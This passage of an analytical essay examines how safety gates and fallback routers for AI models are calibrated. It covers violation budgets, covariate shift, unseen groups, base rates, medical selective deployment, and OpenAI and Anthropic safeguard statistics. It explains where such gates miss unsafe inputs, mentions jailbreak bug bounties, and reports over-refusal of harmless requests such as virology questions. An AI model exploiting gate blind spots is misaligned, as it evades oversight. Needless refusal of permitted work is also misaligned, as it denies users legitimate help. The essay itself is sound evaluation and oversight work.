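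Coverage does not reliably reveal other kinds of change. If unsafe inputs start to look more like safe ones, FPR and coverage both rise while the gate gets worse. Labelling a random sample of passed inputs measures $V$ directly, with no assumption about TPR and FPR. In the example, 100 passed inputs would contain about 9 unsafe ones before the fall to 0.40 and about 23 after it. For a relative standard of safety, though, the operator also has to run the fallback model on the sample and wait for the true outcomes.

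### New inputs, same labelling rule

A change in the base safe rate multiplies the odds that an input is safe by the same factor for every input, so each input's probability of being safe changes. Under *covariate shift*, those probabilities stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes.

In the earlier table of 1,000 inputs, 6.7% of the inputs in the top score band and 21.1% of those in the second band are unsafe. A threshold of 0.6 passes both bands and gives a violation rate $V$ of 15.5%. If these unsafe shares stay fixed while fewer inputs fall in the top band, $V$ rises above 20% once the top band makes up less than about 8% of what passes, but it cannot exceed 21.1%.

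The stricter rule described earlier, which passes an input only if its own probability of being unsafe is at most $\alpha$, would keep $V$ within budget under any covariate shift. But it reduces coverage, and real gates can only estimate those probabilities.

The usual remedy is to reweight the calibration examples. Each one counts in proportion to

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

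which is how common such an input is now compared with how common it was at calibration. Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift in this way. Estimating $w$ needs only unlabelled inputs from both periods, but uneven weights waste data. A standard approximation for the effective number of examples is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If a group made up 5% of calibration inputs and now makes up half of all inputs, 300 examples are worth only about 57. If the group was absent from calibration, the weight is infinite and no reweighting helps. Weighted counts also don't follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies as it stands.

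*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compares reweighting the old calibration data with calibrating on fresh labels when the inputs change. The system runs the model on a multiple-choice question, then gives the model's answer only if its confidence in that answer is high enough. With a 10% risk budget, a threshold calibrated for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of exam questions, MMLU-Pro, let the system answer 28.8% of the questions in another set, ARC Challenge. Reweighting raised this to 37.7%. When calibrated only on labelled ARC questions, the system answered no questions with 25 labels, 27.7% with 50, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500.

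A hundred fresh labels helped more than reweighting the entire old calibration set. The comparison is incomplete, because the table shows coverage but not whether the reweighted threshold stayed within the risk budget on the new questions. Two other models answered nothing with the old threshold.

The gated model can change as well. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold, the error rate among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. They attribute the rise to lower confidence under the new prompt, even for right answers. Lower confidence explains why the model answered fewer questions (67% instead of 87%), but not why a larger share of its answers were wrong; answers with the same confidence must also have become less reliable. Recalibrating on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% and coverage to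 36%. Switching to formal wording did almost no damage.

If someone chooses inputs because they pass the gate, those inputs are not exchangeable with earlier ones, and no certificate or weight computed from the earlier inputs limits the violation rate.

### Groups missing from calibration

Inputs often come in groups, such as types of machine or hospitals, and a deployed gate receives inputs from groups that were not in its calibration data. Zhou and Wang simulated this with six groups. Each group had between 5% and 45% unsafe inputs, and the score separated safe from unsafe inputs better in some groups than in others. They either included all six groups in both the calibration and test data, or calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The strictest-group rule in the last column sets a threshold for each calibration group and applies the strictest one to all groups. The table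 shows how often the violation rate exceeded the budget in 100 runs with the Clopper–Pearson bound and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Budget | Groups mixed | New groups | New groups, strictest-group rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

At the 10% budget, average coverage was 64% with mixed groups and 62% with new ones, so someone monitoring coverage would have had almost no warning. The 95% confidence interval for the 27% is 19% to 37%, well above the 10% that $\delta$ allows. The bound held when the groups were mixed, so the problem was not in the bound.

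The required ratio $C$ helps explain the overruns. At a 10% budget, a group with 5% unsafe inputs has $C = 0.47$ and needs no gate, whereas a group with 45% unsafe inputs has $C = 7.4$. If the three calibration groups happen to be easy, the loosest certified threshold passes nearly everything in them, and then nearly everything in the hard groups too.

Real detectors showed the same pattern. The AUC of the detector of AI-generated images ranged from 0.69 to 0.98, depending on which image generator made the fakes. When Zhou and Wang held three of the seven generators out of calibration, the violation rate stayed within a 20% budget in every run that held out at most one of the three hardest. It exceeded the budget in 21% of runs that held out two of the hardest and in every run that held out all three. But a random draw holds out all three only once in 35 times, so that last result probably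 comes from about three runs out of 100. For one of the machine-sound detectors, valves accounted for essentially all the overruns. The detector's AUC on valves was 0.545, and at a 40% budget it overran in 63% of the runs that tested on valves and in none of the others.

The strictest-group rule cut overruns from 27% to 1% at the 10% budget, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Each calibration group had only 200 examples, and $\delta$ had to cover three groups with 200 thresholds each. A certificate therefore needed at least 83 passed examples from the group, all of them safe. A hard group seldom meets this requirement, and if any group lacks a certificate, the gate passes nothing. At a 20% budget, where 39 safe examples are enough, coverage fell from 90% to 28%.

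The rule also offers no guarantee for new groups, because one of them may be harder than any group in the calibration set, as the remaining 7% of overruns shows. An operator needs labels from the new group. *Medical AI across Data Regimes to Promote Proactive Health* reports that the World Health Organization similarly asks for medical systems to be re-evaluated when they reach new settings or groups.

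### What an average can hide

Even without any change of inputs, a group can be far over budget under a correct certificate, as in the earlier example of merged groups. If a group makes up a share $g$ of the passed inputs, its violation rate can be as high as $\alpha/g$. With a 20% budget, if a group makes up a fifth of the passed inputs, all of its passed inputs could be unsafe.

A crude way to protect every group above a certain size is therefore to cut the overall budget to $\alpha g$. For example, keeping risk within 20% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of passed inputs takes an overall budget of 2%. At $\pi = 0.74$, this cut raises $C$ from 1.4 to 17 and the smallest possible calibration sample from 11 passed examples to 114.

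Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study prediction intervals, such as a range for how far a patient's blood pressure will fall. They want the interval to contain the truth 95% of the time in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. An interval that contains the truth 99.5% of the time across all patients achieves this automatically. They prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can produce essentially shorter intervals than this crude approach.

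### Why no gate can promise a budget for every input

The strongest promise would be that the gate passes an input only if that input has at most probability $\alpha$ of being unsafe. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a version of a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, which shows that such promises are useless when inputs never repeat exactly. The theorem concerns methods that output a set of possible labels. If the set has to contain the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ for almost every input, whatever the distribution, then at almost every non-repeating input it must contain *each* label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With the two labels "safe" and "unsafe", the method can therefore rule out "unsafe" at such an input with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

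The argument also applies to a gate that is allowed to fail with probability $\delta$ on each input. Suppose that, over random calibration sets, the gate passes some region of inputs with probability greater than $\delta$. Part of that region is so small that a calibration set will almost certainly contain no example from it. If every input in that part were unsafe, the calibration data would almost certainly be unchanged, so the gate would still pass those inputs more often than $\delta$ allows. For the guarantee to hold whichever inputs are unsafe, the gate can pass any given input with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, it could do that by ignoring the input and passing a random tenth of all inputs.

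The proof requires that arbitrarily small pockets of unsafe inputs can lie between the calibration examples. If the probability of being safe changes smoothly between neighbouring inputs, such pockets can't exist, and estimates for individual inputs improve with more data. But the guarantee is then only as reliable as the smoothness assumption. The theorem also doesn't apply to inputs that repeat, such as a form with a few tick boxes, because the operator can calibrate on earlier copies of the same input.

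The operator can also settle for fewer guarantees. Vovk shows that calibrating separately within categories fixed in advance gives a valid guarantee for each category. Barber and colleagues allow overlapping groups, such as all patients similar to a given one, and show that the intervals must get wider as the collection of groups gets more complex. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another relaxation, which weights the errors by a function of the input and requires their weighted average to equal the target rate. A function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives the guarantee for that group.

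### Separate thresholds for each group

If each group has its own certificate, the guarantee holds under any change in the mix of groups, provided that the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. The overall violation rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so if every group's rate is at most 10%, the overall rate is too.

Salem and colleagues tested this on ARC Challenge with a 10% budget and $\delta = 0.05$. They divided the questions into thirds (easy, medium and hard) by the model's uncertainty, calibrated on equal numbers of each, and tested on a mix with 50% hard and 17% easy questions. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the budget in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. The typical overrun was small, since Qwen's error rate averaged 9.9%. With a separate threshold for each third, neither model exceeded the budget in any trial.

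The single threshold could have failed only because difficulty was defined by the same score that the threshold uses. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a different model's score to define difficulty. A single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

The full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and the narrowest groups at the bottom. Each group gets its own threshold and an equal share of $\delta$. A question goes first to its narrowest certified group, and if it fails that threshold, the system tries the next group up. The broader group's threshold is set using only questions that went unanswered in the narrower groups, because these are harder than average. The table compares this method with a single threshold when the mix of questions doesn't change.

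| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, tree | Over budget, single threshold | Over budget, tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3% |

The tree lowers coverage by 21 to 37 percentage points, and much of that loss reflects more caution than the budget requires. Qwen's error rate fell to 1.8% when 10% was allowed. Sharing $\delta$ among the five groups accounts for about 11 of the 37 points Qwen lost, and Salem and colleagues attribute the rest to calibrating the broader groups on leftover questions. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the models answered almost no questions at this budget.

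At $\delta = 0.05$, the single threshold should have exceeded the budget in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 9% to 11%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound, but a loose bound can't explain these overruns, just as it couldn't explain those of Uddin and colleagues. Likelier causes are noise in the test set and an uncorrected search over 100 thresholds, similar to the search Uddin and colleagues used. The tree uses the same search within every group, so its stated guarantee doesn't follow from the proof either, although its results were well within budget.

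### Should a system serve only the groups it works well for?

When a group has no certified threshold, the gate sends every input from that group to the fallback. This is statistically cautious, but if the inputs are patients' cases and the gated model is a better diagnostic tool than the fallback, the gate withholds the better tool from some patients because of the group they belong to.

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend, in some cases, releasing a tool only for the groups it works for, rather than delaying it until it works for everyone or releasing it to everyone at once. Their clearest case is a tool that Cambridge researchers built from the records of almost a million women to predict how breast cancer will develop under different treatments. About one breast-cancer patient in a hundred is a man, and the disease differs enough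 between the sexes that predictions for men would be unreliable. Using the tool for men could harm them, while withholding it leaves their care unchanged. Withholding it from women too would be "levelling down", which makes the groups equal by making one worse off and helps nobody.

Vandersluis and Savulescu's harder case is melanoma. The model behind DermAssist, a skin app from Google, was trained on 16,530 images, of which 46 showed the darkest skin type, and validated on 4,146, of which one did, though Google says it gathered more data before launch. The missing data may partly result from past injustice, so excluding dark-skinned patients could add to a disadvantage that medicine helped create. Vandersluis and Savulescu apply the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, which gives benefits to worse-off people more weight, but not infinitely more. A large enough benefit to light-skinned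 patients, who get melanoma about 30 times as often, can therefore justify offering the app despite that exclusion. They stress that nobody has shown that the app provides such a benefit. If it did dark-skinned patients more good than harm despite its errors, they would offer it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group.

Their defence requires that developers say openly who is excluded and why, that excluded patients can easily get good care from doctors, and that someone urgently collects the missing data. Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that permission to sell a "majority" version may weaken the incentive to collect the data, and they want regulators to enforce the plan. They also accept that very small groups may never be included.

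Critics object that the benefits go to the wrong people. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that better average outcomes aren't enough if the people left worse off come mostly from groups that already suffer the most injustice. This counts directly against releasing a poor tool to everyone. How strongly it counts against selective deployment depends on whether people whose own care hasn't changed are worse off when they fall further behind others. Someone who cares about the gap between groups will say that they are, and Vandersluis and Savulescu's comparison with levelling down doesn't fully answer that view, because a person can regret the wider gap without wanting to close it by harming anyone. The assumption that care stays the same also may not hold. If a hospital cuts its dermatology staff because the app handles most patients, those who can't use the app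 will get worse care than before.

Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, say that selective deployment has "an obvious fairness cost" and propose adjusting the threshold for the disadvantaged group instead. They base this on bowel cancer screening, where a stool test misses more cancers in women because women tend to have less blood in their samples. Sweden refers women for a colonoscopy at 40 micrograms of blood per gram and men at 80, which makes detection rates more equal but sends more healthy women for the procedure. They recommend this approach only where the tool misses disease in the group, follow-up carries little risk and a clinician checks the result. They also want the thresholds reviewed regularly, because patterns of disease change.

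As gates, the Swedish policy and selective deployment differ only in degree. Both apply a stricter threshold to one group, and exclusion is a threshold so strict that nobody passes. The Swedish policy is usually the better choice when available, because women keep the benefit of the test. But it requires a score that still ranks members of the group reasonably well, and more than one labelled validation image to set the group's threshold.

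Every version of this policy also needs a way to recognise who belongs to the group. Sex is usually on record, but the patients for whom a model fails may share no recorded label. The alternative is an automatic detector of unfamiliar cases, but Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, warn that it can fail on the patients it should protect, because it may have been trained on the same unrepresentative data as the model. They recommend keeping a clinician involved whenever the result directly affects a patient. If there is no reliable way to exclude people, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay the tool for everyone until it works reasonably well for the groups it now fails.

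## What changes when unsafe inputs are rare?

Suppose one request in 1,000 to a general-purpose AI service is unsafe. The base safe rate $\pi$ is then 0.999, and passing every request gives a violation rate $V$ of 0.1%. The service meets a 1% budget on $V$ without a gate, so meeting that budget adds no protection. Even a gate that blocks safe requests more often than unsafe ones can meet it. The required ratio $C$ is about 0.1, so a gate could pass every unsafe request, stop 90% of the safe ones and still be within budget.

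A budget of 0.01% would make a gate necessary, since $C$ is then 10. But $V$ also falls when harmless traffic grows. If the number of harmless requests doubles and nothing else changes, $V$ halves, although just as many unsafe requests get through. To protect people from unsafe requests, the operator therefore has to limit something other than the unsafe share of the requests that pass.

### Three budgets

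Out of a million requests, 1,000 are unsafe. Take a gate that stops 95% of the unsafe requests and 1% of the safe ones. It passes 50 unsafe requests and 989,010 safe ones. The operator can divide those 50 by the number of requests that pass, by the number of all requests, or by the number of unsafe requests. With $c$ for coverage, this gives

$$V = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{c}, \qquad M = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}.$$

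| Quantity | No gate | This gate | Unsafe requests double | Harmless requests double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $V$ | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.010% | 0.0025% |
| $M$ | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.010% | 0.0025% |
| FPR | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

$V$ and $M$ are almost equal here because the gate passes almost every input. They differ more when the gate passes few inputs. If it passes 20 of 1,000 inputs and 10 of those 20 are unsafe, $M$ is 10/1,000, or 1%, and $V$ is 10/20, or 50%.

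Both $M$ and FPR fall to 0 as the gate passes fewer inputs, so an operator can always meet a limit on either. Even a gate with random scores can keep FPR at 5% by passing a random 5% of inputs. Better ranking lets more safe inputs pass at the same FPR. $V$, however, may stay too high at every threshold, as it did for the gate with an AUC of 0.975.

A limit on $M$, like a limit on $V$, can have no effect, since any limit of 0.1% or more allows every request through. An FPR limit below 100% always requires the gate to stop something. It also doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it still holds if the base safe rate changes, as long as the unsafe inputs look the same as before.

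*Neyman–Pearson classification* means choosing the gate that passes the most safe inputs while keeping FPR below a fixed limit. The best ranking is still by likelihood ratio, and only the rule for placing the threshold changes.

### Marginal and selective deployment risk

Bai and Jin define two of these budgets for harm of any size. Let $L$ be the harm from using the model on an input, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\psi$ be 1 if the input passes and 0 if it doesn't. The *marginal deployment risk* is $\mathbb{E}[L\psi]$, the expected harm per input, counting inputs that don't pass as harmless. The *selective deployment risk* for a batch of $m$ inputs is

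$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_j L_j\psi_j}{\max(1, \sum_j \psi_j)}\right],$$

the expected average harm per passed input, which counts as 0 if nothing passes. If $L$ is 1 for unsafe inputs and 0 for safe ones, the marginal risk equals $M$, and the selective risk approaches $V$ as the batch grows.

Their guarantee for the marginal risk has a short proof. From the calibration data they compute an *e-value* for each new input, a number $W \ge 0$ constructed so that $\mathbb{E}[LW] \le 1$. The input passes if $W \ge 1/\alpha$. Whenever it passes, $\alpha W$ is at least 1, so $\psi \le \alpha W$ always holds, and therefore

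$$\mathbb{E}[L\psi] \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[LW] \le \alpha.$$

This guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$ because the expectation also averages over calibration sets. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a gate whose own risk is above $\alpha$. The certificates in earlier sections limit how often that happens.

Bai and Jin recommend the marginal risk when the total harm must stay within a fixed limit. In their hospital example, 50 patients a day await a prediction, and a marginal limit of $\alpha$ keeps the expected total harm to at most $50\alpha$ a day. But the gate may still pass a few risky cases within that limit. Bai and Jin recommend the selective risk when only low-risk cases should pass, for instance when a clinician will act on every report that the gate lets through.

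Neither fits deliberate misuse very well. Someone who wants help with a weapon has the same chance of getting it however many other people are asking for recipes. That chance depends on FPR and applies to each attempt. At an FPR of 5%, someone who makes 14 independent attempts gets through at least once 51% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from refusals and operators can close accounts. For very severe harms, the operator also needs the expected number of unsafe requests that pass, which is $M$ times the total number of requests. At a million requests a day, the gate in the table passes 50 unsafe ones a day.

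### Ten false alarms for each unsafe request

The FPR limit leaves out the safe requests that the gate stops. The same gate stops 950 unsafe requests and 9,990 safe ones, so only 8.7% of what it stops is unsafe. Call a stopped safe request a *false alarm*. The false-alarm rate is $1 - \mathrm{TPR}$, and

$$\frac{\text{safe requests stopped}}{\text{unsafe requests stopped}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{TPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}} = 999 \times \frac{0.01}{0.95} = 10.5.$$

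The next table gives this ratio for gates that stop 95% of unsafe requests.

| Unsafe requests | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 526 | 105 | 10.5 |

Catching more of the unsafe requests barely helps. If the gate stopped all of them instead of 95%, the ratio would fall only from 10.5 to 10.

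*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about programs that look for break-ins in a computer system's activity logs. The *base-rate fallacy* is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

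He then imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day, with about ten records each, would account for 20 of those records. Even if the detector caught all 20, two thirds of its alarms would be real only if its false-alarm rate were about 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would drop to 58%.

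Axelsson also considered an officer willing to look at 100 false alarms a day. With at most two real alarms a day, about 2% of all alarms would be real, and he expected the officer to stop paying attention. He doubted that any detector could achieve a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch 50% to 70% of intrusions. He acknowledged that his input numbers are assumptions, but the conclusion would hold despite fairly large errors in them.

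He also computed the probability that a record is harmless if it raises no alarm, which is $1 - V$ in the notation used here. This is close to 1 for any detector, and he saw no cause for concern in it. But a detector that never raises an alarm would score 99.998% on this measure, so a high value shows only that intrusions are rare. He predicted that faster computers would produce more log records without a proportional increase in intrusions. That would improve $V$ but also make the alarms less reliable.

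The effect of ten false alarms depends on what happens to the stopped requests. Axelsson's alarms all went to one person with other duties, whereas a gate sends stopped requests to a fallback model. If that model answers almost as well, most users lose little.

The operator can also wait for more evidence before doing anything drastic. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma and analyses policies with a waiting time, since acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious request triggers an alarm 95% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time. The odds that the user is malicious are about 1 to 10.5 after one alarm and 9 to 1 after alarms on two requests in a row, if the alarms are independent given whether the user is malicious. They often won't be, because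 a classifier that misclassifies one of a virologist's harmless questions will probably misclassify the next.

### Finding enough unsafe examples

If the gate stops every unsafe example in the test, the operator needs at least 45 of them to certify an FPR of at most 5% with $\delta = 0.1$. This number comes from applying the earlier minimum-sample formula to unsafe inputs instead of passed ones. When one request in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 45 unsafe examples takes about 45,000 random requests on average, and about 54,000 for a 90% chance of finding enough. If the gate passes one unsafe example, the operator needs 77, which takes about 77,000 requests on average. A gate with a true FPR of 2% has only a 40% chance of stopping all of the first 45.

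Switching to another budget doesn't reduce the work. At this base rate, an FPR of 5% corresponds to an $M$ of 0.005%. To certify that, the operator needs about 46,000 random requests, with no unsafe ones among those that pass the gate. The operator can skip labelling the requests that the gate stops, but those are only about 1% of the total.

When unsafe inputs are rare, small labelling mistakes can greatly distort the gate's measured FPR. If reviewers wrongly mark one safe request in 1,000 as unsafe, 45,000 requests will yield about 45 real unsafe examples and 45 mislabelled ones. The gate correctly passes nearly all of the mislabelled ones, so its measured FPR is near 50%. A second review of the 90 or so requests marked unsafe would catch most of these mistakes with little extra work, but it wouldn't find unsafe requests that the first reviewers marked safe.

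*Enriched sampling* reduces the number of labels needed by sampling where unsafe requests are more common. It suits an FPR limit because FPR is measured only on unsafe inputs, so their proportion in the sample doesn't matter. Suppose 0.1% of requests are unsafe, and a lightweight filter marks 2% of all requests as suspicious, including 80% of the unsafe ones. Then 4% of the suspicious requests are unsafe, so finding 45 unsafe examples takes about 1,125 labels instead of 45,000.

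The catch is that the resulting certificate covers only unsafe requests that the filter can find. If the gate passes 2% of those and 50% of the rest, its true FPR is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 11.6\%,$$

while the enriched sample shows 2%. The two figures are likely to differ in this direction, because a request that looks innocent to the filter will often look innocent to the gate. The extreme case is an operator who takes unsafe examples only from requests that the gate has already stopped. The measured FPR is then 0 whatever the gate does.

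Labelling a random sample of the unsuspicious requests as well would remove this bias, but only about one in 4,900 of them is unsafe, so the sample would have to be large. Without it, the operator has to assume that the gate passes every unsafe request the filter missed. If the filter catches 80% of unsafe requests, certifying an FPR of at most 5% on the suspicious requests then guarantees only that the overall FPR is at most 24%. Checking the 80% figure also requires labelling random requests.

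Operators can also write unsafe examples or collect difficult ones, which assumes that real unsafe requests resemble them. OpenAI does this for conversations about mental health. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. An addendum to the model's system card explains that OpenAI built such tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases where the old model fails pushes the old score down, so the jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement too. (These tests measure the model's answers, but a gate tested on examples chosen because an older gate missed them would have the same problem.)

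### ChatGPT conversations about distress

OpenAI's figures on mental health show that one in 1,000 is a realistic base rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since the categories overlap, at most 0.09% of messages fall into any of them. The shares are higher per user. In a given week, 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a base rate is hard to interpret unless the operator specifies whether it counts messages or people.

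OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. Here, the user's chosen model is the gated model and the reasoning model is the fallback. OpenAI was testing the router by late September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decides message by message and that each switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

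A gate that stopped 95% of the messages in these categories and 1% of all others would reroute at least 11 ordinary messages for each sensitive one. For psychosis and mania alone, the ratio would be 105 to 1. OpenAI makes Axelsson's point in a footnote, saying that it has to accept false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations, as with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Neither announcement gives the router's detection rate, its false-alarm rate or a budget for either. OpenAI's main reported result is that the rate of answers that don't fully meet its standards fell by 65% to 80%. This is a relative change in the whole system's behavior, so it can't show how many sensitive messages the router misses.

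In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped this routing for users who would now get its cheapest model by default, partly on the grounds that GPT-5.2 Instant had become better at such conversations. If the gated model handles distress as well as the fallback does, a gate prevents no harm. But finding out whether it does requires comparing the two models' answers, and the change also saved OpenAI money.

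OpenAI has since worked on another approach to detection. Signs of risk may be spread across many ordinary-looking messages, so it uses summaries to carry safety-relevant context forward. In principle, this improves the gate's ranking because the summary contains information that the latest message lacks.

### Fallbacks for hacking and biology

OpenAI says it expects its cyber safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". This describes the share of traffic the gate stops, $1 - c$, but even a precise figure wouldn't show how much of the stopped traffic is harmless. OpenAI also accumulates evidence over time. Its help pages list a warning that a user's conversations have "multiple flags" for possible cyber risk, and its developer documentation describes action against customers whose suspicious traffic exceeds a "defined threshold".

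When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is again a share of traffic, but it counts sessions instead of requests. If a session had 20 requests and false alarms were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.26% per request would interrupt 5% of sessions, and a rate of 1% would interrupt 18%. The interruption can also last beyond the flagged request. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

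If one session in 1,000 were malicious and 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, at least 98% of those fallbacks would affect harmless users. Anthropic counts a fallback as a false positive only if the request is outside the topics its classifiers target. The classifiers target *dual-use* requests, which could serve good or bad ends, so stopping a legitimate virologist's question can be the intended result. The false-positive rate can therefore be low even when most of the people affected mean no harm.

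The choice of target also makes the published improvements hard to interpret. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports both 60% fewer false positives from the cyber safeguards and 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the change comes from a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests that were correctly stopped under the old rule are now allowed, which reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart. Similarly, Anthropic reported in August that biology fallbacks had fallen by 85%, and the Fable 5.1 announcement described this as 85% fewer alarms on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Without a starting value, readers can't convert either percentage into a false-alarm rate.

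An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. In a test on AI agent tasks, flagged tasks went to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did itself and 17.6% on the diverted ones. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the five-point gap doesn't reliably measure how much switching to Opus 4.8 lowers the pass rate.

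Anthropic's stated priority is close to Neyman–Pearson classification. Anthropic says it tuned the checks first for robustness, even though they sometimes stop harmless technical work, and the biology classifier deliberately includes a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. It chose this over delaying the model by weeks or months. In these announcements, Anthropic gives neither a number for the limit on missed requests that it aims for nor a measured miss rate on real traffic.

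The closest thing to a measured FPR comes from a test by an outside partner, in which Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The launch announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't use it to calculate an upper bound on the compliance rate. Even with that number, the bound would apply only to requests like those in the test. Anthropic also reports that over 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests), although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The hours of unsuccessful attack are evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find, but there is no formula for converting them into an FPR.

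Anthropic evidently measures false alarms. It charges API customers for some refusals that come before any output, in biology, distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor) and the development of advanced language models. It explains that its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. Cyber refusals before any output are free, so Anthropic bears the cost of these refusals in the category with more false alarms.
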